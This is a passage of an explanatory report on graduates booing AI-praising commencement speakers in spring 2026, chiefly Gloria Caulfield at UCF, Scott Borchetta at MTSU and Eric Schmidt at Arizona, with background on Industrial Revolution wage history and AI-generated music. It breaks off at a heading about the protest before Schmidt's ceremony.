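# Graduates who booed Eric Schmidt and other commencement speakers over AI in May 2026

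## The class of 2026 and the spring's ceremonies

In May 2026, graduating students at several American colleges booed guest speakers who told them that artificial intelligence (AI) would reshape their lives and work. On May 8, Gloria Caulfield, a real estate executive, called AI "the next industrial revolution" at the University of Central Florida. The boos started almost immediately, according to Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026). The next day, graduates of Middle Tennessee State University booed the record executive Scott Borchetta for saying that AI was rewriting music production. On May 15, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, spoke through repeated boos at the University of Arizona. That spring, however, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak drew cheers at Grand Valley State University in Michigan, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia,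 drew ovations at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

### How a commencement works

Commencement is the ceremony at which an American college awards its degrees, usually in May or June. Students in caps and gowns sit together in an arena or stadium, with their families in the stands. The president welcomes them, officials hand out prizes and honorary degrees, and an invited guest speaks for perhaps fifteen or twenty minutes. The University of Arizona planned for its 2026 ceremony to last about 90 minutes.

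Many colleges have a committee, sometimes including students, that collects names for commencement speaker, but the president usually makes the final choice. At Marquette University in Milwaukee, President Kimo Ah Yun chose Chris Duffey, an alumnus who heads work on AI systems at the software company Adobe. The student newspaper, Marquette Wire (2026), reported that students and faculty objected as soon as the university announced the choice in February, but Duffey still spoke.

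Universities rarely explain why they so often invite executives and donors to speak, so their reasons have to be inferred from the invitations. The University of Central Florida announced six speakers for the spring (UCF, 2026). One was a hedge fund president who had just given $50 million, the largest gift in the university's history, to establish a business college in his name. Two more, including Caulfield, held senior posts at large companies in the region, and a fourth ran Microsoft's science division. The other two were a Space Force general and the head of an agency that accredits colleges. Middle Tennessee State had recently named its college of media and entertainment after Borchetta. The university said this recognized his commitment to providing technology and training for its students (MTSU, 2026).

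Schmidt also had a link to the university through Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation he founded with his wife. It is developing a privately funded space telescope, and the university will develop instruments for it (University of Arizona, 2026). The university's president mentioned this partnership when announcing Schmidt as speaker, and praised his "enduring legacy of innovation" (University of Arizona, 2026).

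No university described its invitation as thanks for money, and universities have other reasons to invite executives. Families recognise famous names, and a successful career is an easy example to offer graduates. Some speakers also charge no fee. Wozniak donated his time, according to Grand Valley State University's *Apple icon Steve Wozniak to deliver keynote at Winter Commencement ceremonies*. Speakers customarily receive an honorary doctorate, as Schmidt, Wozniak, Huang and Duffey all did. Still, a president who chooses speakers this way will tend to pick people the university works with or hopes to work with. In 2026 many of those people had a stake in AI or ran businesses that were adopting it.

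Large universities often split their graduates by college because space and time are limited. UCF had nearly 10,000 degrees to award and gave each participating graduate five guest tickets. If everyone had come, about 60,000 people would have needed seats in a basketball arena that holds roughly 10,000. Reading 10,000 names at five seconds each would also have taken almost fourteen hours. UCF therefore held six ceremonies over two days. Arizona holds one university-wide celebration in a football stadium, and its colleges hold separate, smaller events that the university calls convocations (University of Arizona, 2026).

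The split matters when comparing how the speakers were received. Caulfield addressed the College of Arts and Humanities and the Nicholson School of Communication and Media. Some of the Nicholson School's graduates are from the College of Sciences, and UCF's *Spring 2026 Commencement* (2026) directed them to the Friday evening ceremony instead of their own college's on Saturday. So her audience included many future writers, artists and journalists, while the engineers and computer scientists graduated the following night. Borchetta spoke to graduates in education and business as well as those of the media college named after him, and Schmidt addressed graduates from the whole university.

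### What an audience can do

The speakers at Arizona included the president (Garimella, 2026, *President's 2026 Commencement Welcome*), the invited guest, and the heads of the undergraduate and graduate student associations. A commencement has no question period, so graduates in the audience could respond by clapping, booing, turning around or leaving. Even leaving may break the rules at some schools. MTSU, for example, told its graduates that they had to stay for the entire event, which it expected to last about two hours.

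Students had protested in each of these ways before. In 2017, graduates of Bethune-Cookman University, a historically Black institution in Florida, booed Betsy DeVos, then the US education secretary, and many stood and turned their backs. DeVos had angered them months earlier by calling historically Black colleges "pioneers" of school choice. At Boston University in May 2023, students booed David Zaslav, the chief executive of Warner Bros. Discovery, and chanted "pay your writers". Hollywood screenwriters had gone on strike that month against his company and other studios, partly to win limits on the use of AI in writing. At Stanford University, the walkout during the 2026 speech by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was the third in three years, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google CEO addresses graduates amid student walkout* (2026).

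DeVos and Zaslav both faced audiences that already objected to them before they spoke. Caulfield's case seems to have been different, since she was hardly a national figure and her audience booed in response to a sentence about AI. Schmidt's case is more mixed. Axios' *Grads boo AI at commencement ceremonies* (2026) reported that the booing began when he walked on stage and grew louder whenever he mentioned AI.

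Booing is also hard to measure. A walkout leaves empty chairs, and The Stanford Daily estimated that 100 to 200 of about 6,000 graduates left, or roughly 2 to 3%. Nobody can make that count from a recording of a dark stadium. Arizona's commencement draws more than 30,000 guests a year besides the graduates, and a few hundred determined people can sound like a crowd. A video can show that the booing was loud enough to interrupt a speaker, but not what share of the class joined in.

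### Four years with ChatGPT

Most of the four-year students in the class of 2026 started college in the late summer of 2022. That November, towards the end of their first semester, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes essays and computer code on request. Computer science was among the fastest-growing majors when they arrived on campus, according to Semafor (2026). In *AI and the Workforce Ahead*, a report for the student job site Handshake, Caston (2026) called the class of 2026 the first to have lived through the change for their whole time in college.

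Students took up AI tools quickly. Rogelberg (2026), in *College students are booing commencement speakers celebrating AI*, cited a Gallup and Lumina Foundation survey in which 57% of US college students used them for coursework every week and 20% every day. Courses were slower to adopt AI. Particle's *AI Mentions Soar in Entry-Level Postings as Students Rethink Majors* summarised Handshake data in which 85% of seniors used AI tools, but only 28% said their courses had made AI a meaningful part of the work. NACE, the association of college career offices and recruiters, found that half of graduating seniors said they were not building AI skills for the future, while a third said they were. Presumably many students did not think of using a chatbot to get through an assignment as building a skill.

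The rules on cheating also changed while they were students, in conflicting directions. Some universities bought AI tools for their students or developed them with AI companies; Arizona State University began working with OpenAI two years before these ceremonies. Individual instructors often banned the same kind of software. *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026* (Hollingsworth and Gecker, 2026) cites Sami Wargo, a digital media graduate of Marquette, who said that most of her classes had forbidden her to use AI, while job advertisements asked her to "collaborate with AI", and that she did not know what that meant. In May 2026, Princeton's faculty voted to supervise all in-person exams, which Rogelberg described as the end of a 133-year-old honor code.

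Maitraye Das, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, found that many students in her research used AI without disclosing it. They feared that it would stunt their critical thinking, but they feared falling behind their classmates more. A student who relies on AI every week can still resent having to use it, so booing it is not necessarily hypocritical.

When these students looked for work, job postings on LinkedIn were drawing twice as many applications as in 2022, Semafor reported, and at the end of 2025 unemployment among recent graduates was above the national rate. One master's student at the University of California, Davis, had applied for 500 jobs. She gave her résumé and each job description to Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, so that her applications would contain the keywords that employers' screening software looks for. Some employers had begun to require AI skills, and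 the consumer goods company Newell Brands stopped hiring people who lacked them. Handshake found that only 10.3% of internship advertisements and 4.2% of those for full-time entry-level jobs mentioned AI, although the second figure had nearly doubled in a year.

### What AI could do by May 2026

In these students' first semester, in 2022, ChatGPT answered one message at a time. By the spring of 2026, companies were selling agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. People with no training in programming could "vibe code", describing software in ordinary language and letting an AI system write it. The student at Davis paid $100 a month for Claude and used it to build sample projects for recruiters, including one that predicts whether an online shopper intends to buy. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, cut a fifth of its staff after concluding, according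 to Semafor, that thousands of AI agents could handle those employees' tasks.

Anthropic estimated in March 2026 that AI could in theory take over 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs. This estimate measures exposure, or how much of the work AI could do or assist with, and does not directly measure how many people will lose their jobs. AI could also perform far worse in practice than in theory. On the day Schmidt spoke in Tucson, Glendale Community College, near Phoenix, used an AI system to read out its graduates' names, and the system skipped many of them and announced others in the wrong order.

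### The ceremonies by date

Press reports differ on some of the dates. Rogelberg put Schmidt's speech on a Sunday, and Hollingsworth and Gecker placed it "over the weekend", but the university scheduled it for Friday, May 15, at 7:30 p.m. MTSU held three ceremonies over May 8 and 9, and Borchetta spoke at the last, at 2 p.m. on May 9. Wozniak gave his address once on May 1 and twice on May 2, according to Grand Valley State University's schedule. The date of comedian Ronny Chieng's appearance at Harvard's Class Day, a less formal event for graduating seniors, is less certain. *Ronny Chieng says what everyone's thinking about AI at Harvard* (General, 2026) dates it to the first Tuesday in June, but Harvard's commencement usually falls in the last week of May.

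The friendlier receptions are less well documented than the booing. The Miami Herald's *Graduates cheered Steve Wozniak's affirmation of humans over AI* was written by a commentator who sat on the stage with him. The report of a "few ovations" for Huang comes from a short item, TechYes' *Commencement x AI, Carnegie Mellon edition* (2026). At the California Institute of the Arts (CalArts), where students booed their own president, Hyperallergic's *CalArts President Booed During Commencement Speech* (2026) described signs about staff layoffs.

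These ceremonies are also a selective sample, since journalists had more reason to write about an uproar than about polite applause. In *Scaring college kids about AI coming for their jobs is the worst*, Schlott (2026) counted at least 25 graduating classes that heard a speech about AI that season, some from speakers who attacked the technology.

| Date (2026) | College | Speaker | Audience | Reaction |
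|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1 | University of Florida | Chris Malachowsky, co-founder of Nvidia | University-wide ceremony | Semafor mentions none |
| May 1–2 | Grand Valley State University | Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple | Over 3,200 graduates, three ceremonies | Cheers |
| May 8 | University of Central Florida | Gloria Caulfield, real estate executive | Arts, humanities, communication and media | Boos at AI remarks |
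| May 9 | Middle Tennessee State University | Scott Borchetta, record executive | Education, business and media | Boos at AI remarks |
| May 9 | Marquette University | Chris Duffey, AI executive at Adobe | Undergraduates | Petition, some boos |
| May 10 | Carnegie Mellon University | Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia | Whole university, over 5,800 degrees | A few ovations |
| May 15 | University of Arizona | Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google | Whole university, about 10,000 degrees | Repeated boos |
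| May 15 | Glendale Community College | Tiffany Hernandez, college president | Community college graduates | Boos at AI name reader |
| May 15 | CalArts | Ravi Rajan, college president | 372 graduates in the arts | Boos, signs about layoffs |
| Late May or early June | Harvard College (Class Day) | Ronny Chieng, comedian | Graduating seniors | Applause for attacking AI |
| June 14 | Stanford University | Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google | About 6,000 graduates | 100 to 200 walked out |

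## Gloria Caulfield at the University of Central Florida

Gloria Caulfield, who does not work in AI, is vice president of strategic alliances at Tavistock Development Company, the real estate firm that developed the Lake Nona district of Orlando. Much of her job is finding corporate partners. UCF (2026) called her the "chief architect and creative force" behind the Lake Nona Impact Forum, a conference on health innovation. She is also president of the Lake Nona Institute, which Kotaku (2026) described as a non-profit that develops technologies for healthier communities. UCF's College of Medicine is also at Lake Nona. Caulfield previously handled partnerships for AdventHealth, the hospital group whose regional head spoke at another UCF ceremony the same afternoon. She studied at the University of Arizona, where Schmidt spoke a week after her UCF speech.

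Caulfield spoke on the evening of Friday, May 8, to graduates who had majored in subjects such as journalism, film and television production, advertising and digital media, according to Mediaite's *College Graduation Speaker Shocked When Students Loudly Boo Her*. UCF's printed programme, *Spring Commencement* (2026), listed the guest's address before the conferral of degrees, so the graduates had to hear it before they could cross the stage.

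### The speech

Caulfield spoke for about 11 minutes, and Chloe Greenberg of Orlando Weekly estimated that roughly three were about AI. Most of the rest was conventional. She thanked the university and told the graduates to "soak in this experience", according to the campus news site Knight News. Then she talked about famous people she had come across through her work, including Jeff Bezos of Amazon, the FedEx founder Fred Smith and two former presidents. She said they had been dreamers who found their passions early and did not let fear hold them back. Her main example was Bezos, who, according to *She Praised AI in Her Graduation Speech* (Shibu, 2026), dreamed of space in high school and got there years later through his own company, Blue Origin.

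Caulfield then praised theatre, music and art as medicine, and cited research on their importance to human health. This was probably the part of her speech closest to both her own work and her listeners' studies. Knight News reported no trouble up to this point, although at least one graduate later complained about the tribute to Bezos too.

She then called change exciting but also daunting, and said, "The rise of artificial intelligence is the next Industrial Revolution." The crowd murmured, she paused, and the booing began, according to 404 Media's *Students Boo Commencement Speaker After She Calls AI the ‘Next Industrial Revolution’*. Caulfield turned around with her hands out and asked, "What happened?" If the people behind her sat as the programme listed them, they included the university's president, provost and several deans. Somebody in the crowd yelled, "AI sucks!" "Okay, I struck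 a chord," Caulfield said. "May I finish?"

Her next sentence was "Only a few years ago, AI was not a factor in our lives." She presumably meant to contrast this with the present, but the graduates cheered before she could. Caulfield laughed and said that "we've got a bipolar topic here", as if the room were divided. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Graduation Speaker Shocked When She's Loudly Booed by Students*, thought she had misread the reaction. That seems right, since people who boo AI have good reason to cheer the time before it. When Caulfield went on to say that AI capabilities were now "in the palm of our hands", the graduates booed again, and she responded, "I love it. Passion, let's go."

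After that the crowd stayed subdued, according to The Blaze's *Commencement speaker praises AI and globalism* (2026). Caulfield compared AI with the internet, email and mobile phones, which had spread around the time of her own graduation. She asked for no "giggles" when she brought up text messages. She said people had feared for their jobs then too, but the technology became a "game changer" for the world economy and led to new businesses like Apple, Google and Meta. (Apple was founded in 1976, long before most people had heard of the internet.) She called herself an optimist and said that AI "alongside human intelligence" could help solve some of humanity's greatest problems, and that many of these graduates would play a part. She ended by stressing the importance of communication and, by Knight News's count, mentioned an industrial revolution for the third time. Knight News mentions no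 boos at that point.

The booing therefore took up a small part of the speech, and the clip that later circulated lasts about two minutes. 404 Media wrote of "thousands of booing graduates". That seems too many unless families joined in, since UCF's ceremonies averaged at most about 1,650 graduates each. Some graduates disliked the speech but kept quiet. One of them, Dillon Delaney, who majored in digital media, told a reporter that listening was "like watching a car crash in real time", according to the Miami Herald's *UCF graduates boo ‘tone deaf' speaker who praised AI*.

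### How the clip spread

UCF streamed the ceremony on YouTube, where Caulfield's full speech begins about an hour and a quarter into the recording. Most people saw the short clip instead, on TikTok and elsewhere. By Sunday night, the software engineer Cabel Sasser had written online that her surprise at misjudging the audience was "instructive". On Monday, May 11, June Sternbach of the satirical newspaper The Onion posted the clip on X, writing that the tech world had not "grappled with how many people despise them and what they make".

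By Wednesday that post had more than 6 million views and 63,000 likes, the Miami Herald reported. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a user's screen, so far fewer than 6 million people may have played the video. Other posts drew millions of views, and nearly all of them sided with the graduates, according to Mediaite. The story reached television by Tuesday, when ABC News ran *UCF graduation speaker met with boos amid remarks on AI* (2026), and friends of Delaney's in Alabama told him they had seen the clip on CNN. The video agency Storyful distributed footage from UCF and Middle Tennessee State, and Connecticut Public (2026) placed stills of the two speakers side by side at the top of its May 20 report on the season's boos.

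The reaction was not entirely partisan. Fox News wrote that Caulfield was "not wrong" about AI but questioned her decision to say so to an arena full of artists. In an Instagram poll by Orlando's News 6, about 88% of respondents chose "get it out of here" as their view of AI, and 12% supported it. Anyone who followed the account could presumably vote, so the poll is better evidence of the mood around the clip than of what young people in Florida think.

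Neither Caulfield nor the university explained what had happened. A reporter left her a voicemail and asked UCF whether anyone reviews commencement speeches in advance, but News 6's *What made UCF graduates boo a commencement speaker talking AI?* (2026) includes no answer from either. UCF's media office and Tavistock did not respond to the Miami Herald's story either. It is unclear whether anyone at the university read the speech beforehand and, if so, whether the line about AI worried them.

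Caulfield's only later comments in the press seem to be from her Instagram account. She called the ceremony "an extraordinary evening" and said she was "humbled" to have spent it "igniting optimism and potential in our future leaders". The lines Kotaku quoted do not mention the boos.

### The industrial revolution comparison

Business speakers often use "industrial revolution" simply to praise a new technology. The World Economic Forum, which hosts executives and politicians at Davos each year, has long promoted the idea of a "fourth industrial revolution", and The Blaze, a conservative outlet, thought Caulfield was repeating the Forum's views. The phrase would probably have gone unnoticed at a conference on health innovation. But it also refers to the period between about the 1760s and the 1830s when British workers moved from hand work to machines. Harrison Dupré wondered whether Caulfield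 knew the word "Dickensian", which evokes the poverty and harsh working conditions of industrial Britain.

Caulfield argued for optimism only briefly, pointing to the internet. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made a fuller case a month later, partly in answer to the boos. In Microsoft's *AI, jobs, and the next generation* (2026), he called AI a "general purpose technology", the economists' term for a technology that, like electricity, is used across the whole economy. He argued that such technologies displace some jobs but create others and change many more. His main example, from the history of painting, would have suited the UCF audience. When the French painter Paul Delaroche first saw a photograph, he declared painting dead. Portrait painting did decline at first, but photography also pushed artists to attempt what a camera could not, and by the 1870s the Impressionists were painting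 light and atmosphere.

Smith's example supports the claim that art survives a machine, but it is less reassuring about artists. The camera arrived in the late 1830s, so a portrait painter who lost customers to it might have waited thirty years for Impressionism, and might not have been good at it. Smith listed AI's automation of entry-level tasks among the causes of a hard job market rather than dismissing graduates' worries as foolish. He expected the wider transformation to take about 25 years.

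Britain's handloom weavers had a similar experience on a much larger scale. The earnings of these skilled workers, many of whom worked at home, collapsed as power looms spread in the early 19th century. Some textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in the 1810s. New mills hired other people, often women and children, on different terms. A graduate in illustration or copywriting who hears "industrial revolution" may well think of the weavers, since AI can also produce a cheaper version of skilled work.

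The economic historian Robert Allen thought the problem went far beyond the weavers. In *Engels' pause* (2009), he compared output per worker with real wages, meaning wages adjusted for the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. He named the gap after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. Over the next sixty years, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%. The average worker in 1900 therefore earned about two and a half times as much in real terms as in 1780, and almost all of the gain came after 1840.

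In Allen's explanation, new machines raised the demand for capital, and the rate of profit climbed from near 10% in the late 18th century to more than 20% by the middle of the 19th. Property owners saved part of those profits and invested them in more machines and buildings. Once there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, wages began to grow along with output. That was around 1840, when someone who had started work at 22 in 1780 would have been 82. If this is right, the promise and the threat were parts of one process, because the high profits of the lean decades paid for the investment that later raised wages.

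Other historians doubt that workers did so badly. Gregory Clark estimated that real wages rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf put the rise at 35%. Allen had already rejected Clark's earlier figures as unconvincing. Nicholas Crafts made a more damaging criticism in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), because he kept Allen's own wage series but used newer estimates of British output. By those estimates, output per worker grew by 15.9% between 1770 and 1820, while real wages grew by 11.6%. The gap widened after 1820 but had mostly closed by 1850.

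Crafts also disputed that workers' share of national income fell. That share equals the wage, measured against the price of what the economy produces, divided by output per worker. Allen had measured wages against the cost of living instead, because he lacked good data on output prices. The two measures give different results because the prices of British factory goods such as cotton cloth were falling rapidly, while workers also spent their pay on other things. Using output prices, Crafts found that labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. Profits' share also rose, while the share going to landowners' rents fell. He concluded that anyone looking for a case of technology seriously reducing labour's share "must look elsewhere".

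This supports the optimist's case, as does another of Crafts' points. Britain's population was growing more than twice as fast as the older economy could have sustained without wages falling. He estimates that such population growth would once have cut real wages by about 25%, so even a small increase was an achievement.

It helps less than it might seem, however. Crafts and Allen disagree about who received the gains, but they agree that ordinary living standards rose very slowly for half a century. An increase of 11.6% over fifty years is about 0.2% a year, too little to notice from one year to the next. Crafts attributes this to slow productivity growth, since steam power contributed little before 1830. If AI raises productivity much faster than steam did, the benefits might arrive sooner, but so might the displacement. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose work Crafts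 discusses, argue that a new technology first displaces workers and later creates tasks that people do better than machines, with no guarantee that the labour market adjusts quickly. The British record cannot show how long that adjustment would take with AI.

Caulfield's sentence left her listeners to work out who would benefit and when. By 2026 the industrial revolution had made almost everyone richer, but people starting a career have to think about the next ten or twenty years, when a great deal depends on whether their own occupation shrinks. People with more money also find it easier to take the longer view. Dave Lee noted in a Bloomberg column, reprinted by The Royal Gazette as *AI the unwanted guest at graduation ceremonies* (2026), that UCF graduates earn on average about half as much as those of Carnegie Mellon, where Huang spoke that same weekend. The internet, which Caulfield chose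 as her reassuring example, was an awkward one for an audience that included journalism graduates, because it made Google and Meta rich largely through advertising, some of which had once paid newspaper reporters' salaries.

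## Scott Borchetta at Middle Tennessee State University

Scott Borchetta spoke in Murfreesboro, near Nashville, less than a day after Caulfield's speech in Florida. Unlike her, he had spent his career in a business that many of his listeners hoped to enter. He founded the record company Big Machine in 2005 and built it on Taylor Swift, whom he signed at 15 after every major label in Nashville had turned her down, according to MTSU's *Agent of Next* (2026). In 2019 he sold the company, including the master recordings of Swift's first six albums, to the firm of the music manager Scooter Braun. Swift had wanted to buy the masters herself. She responded by re-recording old albums and eventually bought the originals, according to the radio station 92.9 NIN.

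Borchetta first came to the university at 19, when his band recorded in its studios with the help of a student who had booked time there. He later gave up playing because the record business "came pretty easy" by comparison. He and his wife pledged $15 million to the media college and had given $10 million of it when the college took his name in August 2025, according to Country Aircheck's *MTSU Re-names College For Scott Borchetta*. The money paid for building upgrades and student trips to the Grammy Awards, among other things. President Sidney McPhee said he had suggested the new name to the trustees in honour of the donation, according to the student newspaper MTSU Sidelines (2025).

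The college teaches audio production, songwriting, music business, journalism, animation and film. Graduates of the education and business colleges also heard the speech, and nobody seems to have established who booed.

### From Napster to AI

Early in the speech, Borchetta called AI the industry's biggest challenge, and the crowd was still with him, according to Gizmodo's *The Booing Will Continue Until Commencement Speeches Improve* (2026). He went back to 1999 and Napster, a service that let people share songs for free. Record executives panicked and sued their own customers. According to the summary of his account in Moneywise's *You can hear me now or pay me later* (2026), Napster collapsed within two years, but the streaming services that followed permanently changed how the industry made money. Borchetta said he had tried to "sound the alarm" when Spotify was about to finish off the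 CD.

He called streaming a "delivery tool" that artists had to understand. He also considered AI a tool, but "a much bigger genie, and it ain't getting back in the bottle". He said most of his artists over 30 were "deathly afraid" of it, and he told them that an unused tool was like a fine instrument left in its case.

Whiskey Riff's *Big Machine Records CEO, Scott Borchetta, Booed At Commencement Ceremony* (2026) described murmurs and boos whenever Borchetta mentioned AI. Most other accounts have the booing start later, when he said, "AI is rewriting production as we sit here." He had already called himself and the graduates "the agents of next" and warned that their industry could change in a heartbeat. He had also said that streaming "rewrote the economics" and social media "rewrote the discovery model".

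In music, production means making a recording, from the arrangement to the final mix, and some of these graduates were receiving degrees in it. The first boos were scattered, according to the music site Stereogum. Borchetta raised his eyebrows and replied, "I know it. Deal with it." He repeated that AI was a tool, which made the booing louder. "You can hear me now, or you can pay me later," he said, apparently adapting an old advertising slogan for oil filters. Moneywise reported that some laughter followed. He then told the graduates to "do something about it" and added, "It's a tool. Make it work for you."

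He also told them that "the things you learned in your first year here may already be obsolete". Some coverage made this sound harsher. Boing Boing's *Another graduation speaker hypes AI to boos* (2026) reported him as saying that what the students had learned at the university was "already obsolete", leaving out "may" and the reference to the first year.

Most short clips left out the advice Borchetta gave once the crowd had quietened. He warned the graduates to put their effort into "the skill and art of creation" rather than any one platform. Platforms come and go, he said, but great content and storytelling keep their value, and AI would not change that, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *CEO defends AI after graduates boo commencement speech* (2026). He told the graduates that nobody could disrupt their judgment or automate their taste. He ended by saying it was an honour that many of them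 had his name on their degree.

Borchetta's speech was more careful than the clip suggests. Its last part should have pleased a room of creative graduates, but it came after he had said "deal with it."

### Ten days before the clip spread

MTSU's own report of the weekend quoted Borchetta's remarks about the genie and the fine instrument and his advice about creation, but did not mention the boos. MTSU Sidelines reported that many graduates and other audience members booed. Gizmodo's writer found the booing barely audible in the video, perhaps because the recording mainly captured the speaker's microphone, so the size of the protest is even harder to judge at MTSU than in Florida.

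Borchetta's speech drew little attention outside Tennessee at first. The Independent's *You can hear me now or pay me later* (2026) appeared on May 19, ten days after the ceremony and four days after Schmidt's speech in Arizona. By then the Florida clip was famous, and people were looking for more examples. Borchetta could hardly have learned from the booing of Schmidt and Caulfield, as Boing Boing implied when it wrote that he "did not get the memo", because he spoke six days before Schmidt, and Caulfield's clip went viral only after the weekend.

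The graduates in Murfreesboro were very unlikely to be copying those in Orlando, since the two ceremonies were less than 24 hours apart. The two audiences seem to have reacted the same way independently. Schmidt's audience, by contrast, had had several days to see Caulfield's clip.

The university told the video agency Storyful that it remained "compassionate about our students' concerns and questions about AI affecting their careers". It added that Borchetta had encouraged students to explore AI as a tool and reminded them that human creativity would always matter most. That is a fair summary of the speech, although it leaves out "deal with it". A columnist in the Nashville Scene wondered whether rich people were now paying universities for the pleasure of demoralizing their students. Borchetta does not appear to have commented publicly since the speech.

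### The streaming comparison

Borchetta argues for AI by comparing it to file sharing and streaming. Labels fought file sharing and lost, then made money from streaming once they learned to use it. By that reasoning, someone entering music now should learn AI early instead of waiting for it to go away.

As a forecast of the industry's behavior, this has held up fairly well. Suno, whose software generates complete songs on request, has followed a path similar to that of the early streaming services. The major labels sued it in June 2024. Warner Music settled in November 2025 and agreed to license its music, and the music companies BMG and Believe later signed deals too. In September 2026 Suno released v6, a new set of models trained partly on music licensed from these partners, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026).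 Schwarzkopp (2026) reported in *Der KI-Round-up* that by December Spotify was building a tool for remixing songs and large labels had licensing deals with several AI companies.

Universal and Sony are still suing Suno over its earlier models, and in September they also went to court over v6, Schwarzkopp reported. Suno has admitted taking audio from YouTube for training. In July it lost a copyright case in Munich to GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. In October the publisher Reservoir sued over songs by Joni Mitchell, Johnny Cash and others, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026). Any of these cases could make AI music more expensive or change who gets paid for it, but they seem unlikely to make it disappear because many large companies now have a stake in it.

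The analogy is weaker on who benefits. Streaming rescued the labels, but Gizmodo cited New York Times figures from 2021 showing that only 13,000 of the seven million artists on Spotify, about 0.2%, received $50,000 or more in royalties. Many of the seven million were presumably hobbyists who never expected to make a living from music, so the figure exaggerates the problem. Still, "make it work for you" was easier advice for Borchetta to follow because he owned a record company. Because radio stations wanted Big Machine's recordings, he was able in 2012 to persuade the broadcaster iHeartRadio to pay the label and its artists when its stations played them, which American radio had never done before.

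A new graduate has no catalogue to license. Session musicians, who play on other people's records, usually earn a fee and own no part of the recording. When a label licenses its catalogue to an AI company, the label receives the money first, and the performers' share depends on their contracts. Swift's dispute with Borchetta showed that even a star may have little say over recordings that somebody else owns.

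As Borchetta's own phrase suggests, streaming also differed from AI because it was a tool for delivering music that somebody still had to make, whereas Suno can make the music too.

### How much AI music people hear

The best public figures come from Deezer, a French streaming service that has used software to detect fully AI-generated tracks since early 2025. At first it found about 10,000 new ones a day, according to ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms*. In April 2026, shortly before Borchetta's speech, it found almost 75,000 a day, or 44% of all uploads, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). By October it found nearly 90,000 a day, and AI-generated tracks made up more than half of uploads on the busiest days. These reports include no comparable count from Spotify, but it has removed 75 million spam tracks, according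 to Stenlund's *Skivbranschen tvingas närma sig AI-musik* (2026).

Few people choose to listen to this music, although it makes up half of all new tracks. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, put fully AI-generated tracks at 1 to 3% of Deezer's streams and found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Typically, someone uploads many tracks and has bots play them to collect royalties. If the same share still applies, real listeners to AI tracks account for only about 0.15 to 0.45% of streams.

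This is probably the best evidence for Borchetta's optimism, but Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so its users are less likely to find them than users of services that don't. Among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. A single track is not much, but most listeners surveyed thought they had none. Deezer also sells its detection software, so it has a commercial reason to publicise the problem.

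In a 2025 survey for Deezer, 97% of listeners could not tell two AI songs and one human song apart. If passing meant labelling all three correctly, they did worse than they would have by guessing at random, so many must have mistaken the AI songs for human ones. Musicians probably cannot count on audiences to hear the difference.

### Session and production work

Upload figures are weak evidence of whether engineers and session players are losing work. An advertising agency that uses an AI jingle instead of hiring a composer doesn't have to upload it to Deezer. Deezer's chief executive has also said that tracks made partly with AI are harder to detect than fully generated ones, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026), so a record on which software replaced the drummer could easily pass as human-made.

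CISAC, an international body representing organisations that collect creators' royalties, estimated with the consultancy PMP Strategy that nearly 25% of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, could be at risk from AI by 2028. This is a forecast from an organisation that campaigns for creators, and revenue "at risk" may not be lost. It also covers creators' revenues in general, whereas a studio engineer's income comes mostly from fees.

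AI's likely effects on music work differ from job to job. Songwriters use rough recordings called demos to sell songs to artists. A songwriter who cannot afford a band can now use AI to hear an arrangement within minutes, and may write more songs as a result. That makes AI a tool for her but a competitor to the guitarist she would once have hired. An engineer who mixes faster with AI might take on more clients, or might find that clients have started mixing their own records. Which happens more often depends on how much extra music people will pay for, which is hard to predict when so much music is already free.

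Listeners make a similar distinction between help and replacement. Wendel (2026) reported in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that, in an Ipsos poll of 9,000 people in eight countries, 45% would accept their favourite artist using AI to produce, mix or master tracks, while 54% found it unacceptable for the artist to create a full track with little human involvement. Mixing and mastering are audio engineers' work, so the public's dislike of AI songs may protect singers and songwriters better than engineers. Among Americans, only 37% agreed that AI was a valuable tool for musicians, down 17 points in a year.

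Borchetta's advice to invest in creation over platforms looks better in hindsight. Suno had already capped subscribers' monthly song downloads when it released v6 and retired all its previous models on the same day. Anyone whose way of working depended on an older model had to start again. But this advice is in tension with his other advice, because AI music services are themselves platforms, and skill in using one may become outdated as quickly as anything a student learned in their first year.

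Borchetta's claim about taste is less certain. Suno makes two versions of each song and records which one the user prefers, so that later models produce more of what people like. It is trying to automate taste, or at least average taste. Borchetta's best reply may be his remark in January that he did not need a singer who sounded like the country star Tim McGraw, because he already had McGraw. He looks for artists at the edge of the mainstream, and software that learns from popular preference may be bad at finding them. But very few graduates start out as such artists, and most begin with demos, jingles and other people's records, where clients often want something familiar, quickly and at a low price.

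## Eric Schmidt at the University of Arizona

Unlike Caulfield and Borchetta, Eric Schmidt had helped build the industry he was describing. He ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and was its executive chairman until 2015. In 2025 he gave a TED talk called "The AI Revolution is Underhyped", according to The Daily Wildcat, the student newspaper. He was also the only one of the three to face an organised protest, which was prompted mainly by a lawsuit, so the boos in Tucson are harder to interpret than those in Orlando or Murfreesboro.

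### The protest before the ceremony

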